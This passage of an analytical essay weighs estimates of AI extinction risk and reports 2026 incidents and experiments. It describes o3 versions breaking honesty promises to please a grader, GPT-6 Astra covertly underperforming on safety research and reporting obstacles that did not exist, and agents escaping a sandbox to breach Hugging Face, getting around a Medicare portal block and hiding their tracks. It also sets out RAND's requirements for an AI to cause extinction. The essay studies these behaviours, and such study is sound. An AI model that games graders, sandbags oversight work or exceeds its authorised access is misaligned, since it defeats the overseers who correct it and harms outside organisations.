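The low response rate is another weakness. The 51% of respondents who estimated at least a 10% chance were about 760 people, or 4% of those AI Impacts invited, and nobody knows whether the people who didn't respond were more or less worried. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round for its framing and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat comparable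 to nuclear weapons.

The criticism of the framing has some support. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about a more probable harm. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The researchers also disagreed about slowing down. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower one and 34% a faster one.

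Researchers may have become more worried since December 2024. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But the poll was small, and "major risk" could mean much less than extinction.

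### Forecasting tournaments

Most AI researchers have no training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought them together with people who have that training. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October, that included specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

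Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that participants worked in teams, argued with one another and competed for cash prizes. The organisers hoped that participants with two kinds of expertise would reach a shared estimate, but on most of the risks they did not.

One possible reason is that the sceptics didn't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so their fear may explain their familiarity. If ignorance were the main cause, months of argument with specialists should have changed the superforecasters' estimates more than it did.

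It seems more likely that the two groups started from different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters usually begin by asking how often similar things have happened, and no technology has ever killed everyone. Specialists are more likely to begin with what a superintelligence could do. Each group can hear the other's full case and still think it irrelevant. Nothing that happened in those five months could have proved either group wrong.

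The two groups' forecasting records don't settle the argument either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. But the specialists did better on AI. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that then happened, against 24.6% for the specialists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that superforecasters underestimated progress most over the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts underestimated it less and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

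This is a good reason to discount superforecasters' views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to discount their views on whether it would kill everyone. Suppose a superforecaster gave 0.38% partly because they thought superintelligence had only an even chance of arriving by 2100. Becoming certain of its arrival would double their estimate to 0.76%, which is still a quarter of the specialists' figure. The rest of the gap comes from how dangerous each group thinks a superintelligence would be, and a record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't test that.

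The gap between the two groups' estimates also matters less for policy than one might expect from its size. A rule that costs a trillion dollars and cuts the risk by a tenth is justified if the risk is at least about 0.3%, and even the superforecasters' estimate is just high enough. The choice of estimate changes the answer mainly for measures that cost more or reduce the risk less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer work gives figures closer to the superforecasters'. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance of happening before the end of 2030, rising to 2% for the period up to 2050. Their figure for extinction would presumably be lower, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

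The same post introduces a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Kauk asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. But 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published estimates. If so, their answers add little to the surveys they learned from.

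### Estimates from inside the companies

The estimates that reached the widest public came from company staff. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He also said that executives and senior researchers choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. Coxon gave no probability, and he was reporting what his colleagues believe.

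Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was a personal view and that Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, for which he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. A summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

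Other current and former staff have also estimated the chance of human extinction, some of them putting it much higher. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Geoffrey Irving's and Marcus Williams's figures, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives Neel Nanda's, and Alexander's essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's.

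| Person | Company | Estimate | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Formerly OpenAI | About 80% | None reported |

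Averaging this column would be a mistake. Williams's figure describes a world without regulation, so someone who agreed with it but expected governments to act could put the overall risk much lower. These people are also far from a random sample. Irving and Nanda spoke in a video series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative, with too many from safety teams. People often join a safety team because they already think AI is dangerous. They also read and talk to one another, so their opinions are not independent evidence.

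Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Money is a less convincing explanation for the warnings. Alexander notes that most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey are academics without company ties, and that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. The estimates don't quite support Alexander's further claim that independent experts are just as concerned as company staff. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction alone at more than 10% within ten years, while the median researcher's 10% includes disempowerment and has no deadline. The staff who speak publicly appear to be more worried than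 the field as a whole, and selection could explain that without any dishonesty.

### Extinction and other bad outcomes

Writers misreport Dario Amodei's estimate more often than any other. Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute cites this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But in an earlier interview, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and included harm done by people, organisations and states. A war fought with AI or a lasting dictatorship would seem to qualify, so someone could share Amodei's figure and still think extinction very unlikely.

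The problem is worse with surveys about catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led from MIT, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over several anonymous rounds. They judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, which is about $12 for each person on Earth. Such results are almost no help in judging whether AI will kill everyone.

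The warnings of November 2026 need the same care. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Humanity would survive either event. The article adds that even within the AI safety community, most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

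### What the numbers can and cannot establish

About half of a large group of AI researchers surveyed put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. A legislator can't fairly dismiss that as the view of a few eccentrics or present it as a consensus.

None of these figures is a measured frequency, and they can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. When a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the estimates. If it survives, the evidence may still be weak. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. Both expect humanity to survive, so survival would favour the lower estimate by only 99.9 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1.

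Experts often admit that their estimates are uncertain. Alexander gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as between 10% and 50%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists it as 50%. In a more recent interview cited by Harford, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected in the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that with scientific claims, "you need to be able to prove or disprove them." The objection is fair when applied to a bare percentage, but less so when applied to the reasoning behind it. For example, researchers can test whether AI systems deceive the people who supervise them.

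Forecasters have tried to avoid the problem by predicting smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard includes forecasts of events that kill as few as a thousand people, which can be checked against what happens. Arvind Narayanan, who rejects probabilities of extinction as guesses, advises the institute's expert panel and calls it extremely valuable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say they object to forecasts of extinction, not to forecasting in general.

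A good record on small disasters justifies some trust in a forecaster about large ones only if the two have similar causes. Accidents and cyberattacks might well worsen gradually, with many small cases before a large one. An AI that hid its aims until it was strong enough to win would give no such warning, so a forecaster who had been right about every smaller disaster could still miss it. When more of the 2022 tournament's predictions come due in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine part of this question by comparing participants' accuracy over five to eight years with their views on extinction (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

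## Evidence from experiments and from incidents

Estimates of extinction risk differ so much partly because the people who give them rarely describe how everyone would die. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic to warn about the risk, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. Researchers have nevertheless worked out what an AI would need to kill everyone, and have tested some of the ways models might become dangerous. In 2026, AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers.

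### What extinction would require

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they first hypothesized that it could not, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

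Nuclear war fitted that hypothesis. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The researchers found disease harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the researchers judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. They also found that ordinary climate change would leave places near the poles habitable, but that some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. If an AI had enough of these gases produced without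 anyone noticing, they could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The Sociable summarises RAND's full report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could do great damage if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

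An AI could meet the requirement for an objective without anybody intending it to. As in Bostrom's paper clip example, it could adopt killing everyone as a step towards some other goal. Vermeer himself thinks developers might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

Another objection is that RAND mostly considered an AI attacking a world that people still run. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such dangers, published a reply to RAND on LessWrong. One commenter there pointed out that an AI already in control would have years to find the isolated survivors of a pandemic. This seems right, but the AI would first face the difficulty of taking control from people who could still switch it off.

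### AI help for novices in a laboratory

People could also use AI to make a pathogen themselves. Experiments can help show whether AI makes this much easier for someone without training. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of the participants could search the internet, and the researchers also gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

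Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Some results suggested that AI helped a little. The people who had it did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

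The trial left out some obstacles an attacker would face, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain the materials. But they were novices using models that are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist would be better at telling good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Even a participant who completed every task would have made a known virus under simplified conditions, which is very far from RAND's combination of pathogens.

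People do ask AI companies for help with dangerous biology. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. The request alone isn't enough to tell whether the block prevented a disaster or merely obstructed a legitimate scientist.

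### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

The warnings about loss of control depend on whether training gives models the aims that their developers intend. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even where its developers would want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell by watching the model which aim it has learned.

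Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, without the safety training that companies normally add. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

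| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across a wider set of 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also sided more often with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to anything it had read.

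The experiment used an older model without safety training and deliberately set honesty against the grader, so it doesn't establish that a product on sale would behave this way. But the 9% figure is also worrying, because it suggests that the late version kept its promises largely when it expected the grader to reward that. A regulator's safety test is also a kind of grader, so a model could pass it by doing what the testers appear to want and then behave differently when nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues add that more training may not solve the problem, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores just as well as one with the intended aims.

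### Weaker work on safety research

In August 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, some of its researchers noticed that the model was oddly bad at safety work. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, on sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes OpenAI's investigation. Its researchers wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. They scored the work against a hidden list of items.

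Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects reactions to this finding in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, called it "terrifying if true". Others thought Astra was avoiding work that resembled tasks it was trained to refuse, such as helping another model evade its monitors.

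OpenAI's data favour the milder explanation. The gap was still 4.7 percentage points after the researchers excluded open refusals and cases where Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when they excluded every case where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%, as one would expect from excessive caution. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities, though it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

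Even if this explanation is right, a researcher who doesn't know that a model is holding back may conclude that a promising safety method has failed. An open refusal would avoid this problem, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that a model with the right aims would tell the user that it didn't want to help. The gap also grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that one of its graders scored covert underperformance relatively well compared with open refusal or complete work. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the behaviour, but the pattern resembles what Højmark and colleagues found in o3.

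### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which it did not intend to release, could hack. It ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its products, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on these models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they did so because they were trying to solve the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

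The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and data, copied four private code repositories and attacked one other company's service. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The agents had reached five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to the test, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. It reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

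The warnings OpenAI missed are in some ways more worrying than the damage. In May its agents began leaving messages for one another, which nobody had planned, and an internal team saw some of them using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test. Staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, they discovered that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They took the infrastructure offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again the next day.

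On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently had not known about the attack on an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's early public account consisted of seven bullet points, judging by the headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In its later and far more detailed technical report, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

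In a post about Astra's release, OpenAI concludes from tests carried out after the incident that the safeguards on its products would have prevented it. OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's announcement of Astra.

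That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The first answer doesn't apply to tests like this one, where OpenAI had turned off the safeguards to measure what its models could do.

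### OpenAI's pause in training

The Indian Express reports that in August OpenAI slowed the growth of its training, postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened the controls on its research systems. The pause was partly meant to ensure that the company could monitor its models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "very valid" to worry that models might learn to disable or evade their monitors, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026).

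The pause shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work without a law or an agreement with its rivals. There is less evidence that the time made the next model safer to supervise. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and warned that it was more likely than earlier models to conceal or disguise its reasoning. Two weeks is very little time for safety research, so this is only weak evidence against longer pauses. But it is a reason to judge a pause by what researchers achieve during it rather than by its length.

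### The Australian Medicare portal

An incident in Australia caused less damage than the Hugging Face breach, but it is harder to explain as the result of an unusual test. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to certain information, and the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

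Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent viewed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's agents had also visited three other government sites, where they appeared to have obtained only public information.

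In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something, and they attacked the wrong target. In the Australian incident, the task was to look up some figures, and a person given the same task would have stopped or asked for permission. An agent can therefore break into a computer system during routine work, without a malicious user or instructions to hack.

The Australian government's systems missed the intrusion, and OpenAI found it only weeks later, in August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This delay angered the government more than the harm done.

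The same review turned up other cases, six of which OpenAI published in mid-September. Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that the list had grown to 19 by the 16th, with most of the cases dating from May or June. Anthropic has disclosed that its systems broke into computers at three organisations. These disclosures show that the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated event, but calculating a rate of misbehaviour would require the number of tasks that agents completed normally. They also include only the cases that the companies found and chose to publish.

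### From break-ins to extinction

Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, treats the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI will pursue its own interests, and describes superintelligence as having "its own aspirations and preferences". The incidents are poor evidence for that, because in both breaches the agents were trying to complete tasks that OpenAI had set. But the fear of losing control doesn't depend on AI having aspirations. An agent that ignores a prohibition because it obstructs an assigned task is behaving like Bostrom's paper clip maker, on a tiny scale.

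The evidence is strongest for concealment, one of RAND's four requirements. Bensinger reports that the agents at Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI took about a week to notice the break-in. Its GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. Nothing in these incidents suggests that an agent aimed to kill anyone or controlled weapons or factories. None of these agents could have kept running without people to maintain and power their computers.

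In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it for spam and propaganda. It released the full model about nine months later, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Critics cite this as proof that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, says that predictions of an AI apocalypse lack a sufficient scientific basis, though he also thinks that a company should slow down if it believes its own systems are becoming uncontrollable. The GPT-2 episode is a good reason to distrust the companies' predictions. It is a weaker reason to doubt their disclosures of the 2026 break-ins, because those had already happened and the victim of one had reported it first.

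The more surprising the incidents would be if AI were going to turn out safe, the more they should raise someone's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a person thought such break-ins 90% likely if AI will eventually kill everyone and 60% likely if it will not. Seeing them should multiply the odds of extinction by 1.5, which would raise an estimate of 3% to about 4.4% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.57%. If the same person had thought break-ins only 10% likely if AI turns out safe, the 3% would become about 22%. The smaller increases seem more reasonable, because software that finds unintended ways to complete a task is a familiar problem and companies can correct many such failures. But Mowshowitz recalls that testing whether models would sabotage safety research used to seem "silly and paranoid", and anyone who thought so has more reason to be surprised by the incidents.

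People who favour early action reply that conclusive evidence of extinction would come too late to use. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND recommend in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments and developers prepare now by improving their safety practices and building security into systems from the start. Vermeer, who is more sceptical about extinction, also supports AI safety research, along with better pandemic surveillance and limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. But Vermeer rejects shutting AI down as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

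The Hugging Face breach is a small example of waiting too long. OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents attacked another company, and at each stage somebody could reasonably have said that nothing serious had happened yet. Weak evidence was enough to justify stopping the tests in June, because OpenAI would have lost little by doing so. The same evidence would not have justified stopping all frontier training, because the losses would be far greater.

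## The comparison with atomic weapons

The case for banning private atomic bombs never depended on weighing small incidents like these, because two explosions in August 1945 had shown what the bombs could do. People who compare AI to the bomb hope to borrow some of that certainty. But the comparison runs together three claims:

- AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.
- Governments should restrict private access to AI as they restrict private access to nuclear weapons.
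- The institutions that control nuclear technology are a good model for controlling AI.

A person can accept any of these and reject the others. AI could be as dangerous as the bomb and still be impossible to control the way bombs are controlled, because a model is a file rather than a heavy object containing rare metal. Nuclear institutions could also be worth copying even if AI is much less dangerous. Airlines report accidents to regulators, as nuclear power stations do, even though a plane crash could not end humanity.

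### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The closest precedent for the extinction argument dates from 1942. About eight physicists were working in Berkeley on the theory of atomic weapons when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. If the heat fused nitrogen nuclei, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction could then spread through the whole atmosphere.

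Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, prints an account by the physicist Hans Bethe. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe, who later led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could fuse and found fusion "incredibly unlikely". Teller later asked another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to study the problem in more detail.

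In a 1946 paper described by the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin found that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could spread, even if fusion was much easier to start than anyone expected. They still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out igniting the air or the oceans under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

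The best-known estimate of the risk from the first atomic bomb test is doubtful. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test, called Trinity, after calculating the chance of disaster as slightly less than one in three million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives the figure as three in a million, about nine times higher, and says it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who apparently never corrected her. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the two figures imply roughly 770 and 6,900 expected deaths. Either number might have seemed acceptable in a war that killed tens of millions, but only if someone had actually calculated the risk.

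Jason Matheny, while director of the research centre CSET, said that the calculations came only after the test. Bethe's account contradicts this, although the detailed 1946 paper did come a year after the Trinity test. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were relying on "longer extrapolations from known facts". The physicists seem to have had good reasons to think the test was safe, but outsiders could not check those reasons.

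One outsider, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman, warned in 1946 that an underwater atomic test might ignite the sea. He admitted knowing little nuclear physics, but thought the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. His warning reached the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

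Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) recommends the physicists' discipline to people who warn about AI. The history supports that advice less than it seems to. Teller had no evidence that a bomb would ignite the air, only a mechanism that nobody had ruled out, and his colleagues thought this was enough reason to investigate before anyone exploded one. Developers following the same practice today would show that a system is safe before building it, which is closer to what the campaigners want.

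Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI developers have no theory comparable to the physics Bethe could rely on. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark urged companies in 2025 to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Without such a theory, any figure the companies gave now would be another expert estimate.

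### What the bomb's danger shows about AI

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) call nuclear weapons a known and quantifiable existential risk and say that hard scientific evidence for such a risk from AI is lacking. That was a fair description of AI in June 2023. Experiments and break-ins have since added some indirect evidence, but no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has occurred.

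Their description of the bomb is more questionable. They cite calculations that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation, but the RAND researchers who studied extinction thought some people would probably survive the use of all 12,000 in the world. If RAND is right, an AI that could kill everyone would be more dangerous than all of those weapons combined.

Governments banned private bombs because one bomb could destroy a city, not to prevent extinction. When the United States passed its ban in 1946, nobody had enough bombs to threaten humanity. This helps the case for restricting AI, because supporters of a ban on private access don't have to prove a risk of extinction. They would have to show that a model lets one customer or a small group kill on a similar scale. The laboratory trial with novices had limits, but it came nowhere near showing that.

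The comparison is also a poor guide to a disaster that builds slowly. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* suggests that AI's effects may be less like a sudden nuclear attack than like a nuclear winter, with disruption spreading unpredictably from one global system to another. If so, a government may have no single dangerous object to confiscate.

### What the Atomic Energy Act took away

A year after Hiroshima, the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, along with nearly every plant that could produce them. The government compensated anyone who had already owned such material. People could still own ordinary uranium, but once it was mined, they needed a licence to transfer more than a trivial amount.

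Congress also protected research. Laboratories could keep equipment too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Act directed the Commission to distribute enough material for widespread independent research and allowed it to supply some for medical treatment, provided no applicant received enough for a weapon. Proposals to regulate AI models above a certain amount of computing power would similarly exempt smaller models. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which depends on physics, the computing power needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods.

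The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* makes it a crime to possess an atomic weapon or knowingly take part in developing one, except in work that the government has authorised. The penalty is 25 years to life in prison. But a company may own a nuclear reactor if it has a licence, so people who point out that nobody is free to own an atomic bomb are describing only part of nuclear law.

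Today's AI models mostly do ordinary work, so they have more in common with a nuclear reactor than with a bomb. ChatGPT's customers can use a model without a copy of its parameters, just as a power company's customers can use electricity without access to nuclear fuel. Rules restricting access to parameters could leave most users with the products they have now, and would mainly affect people who want to run powerful open-weight models themselves. One difference is that a chatbot's answer can itself be dangerous, while electricity from a reactor is the same as any other electricity.

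The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a weak precedent for overriding users' objections. Congress could ban private atomic bombs without taking anything useful from the public, whereas many people use AI every day for work, medical advice or company. Supporters of restriction have to argue separately that a democracy should take such a product away.

### If AI is a bomb, who should hold it?

Congress also wanted to preserve a military advantage, and the Act made "the common defense and security" its paramount objective. Anyone who compares AI to the bomb invites governments to reason about AI in the same way.

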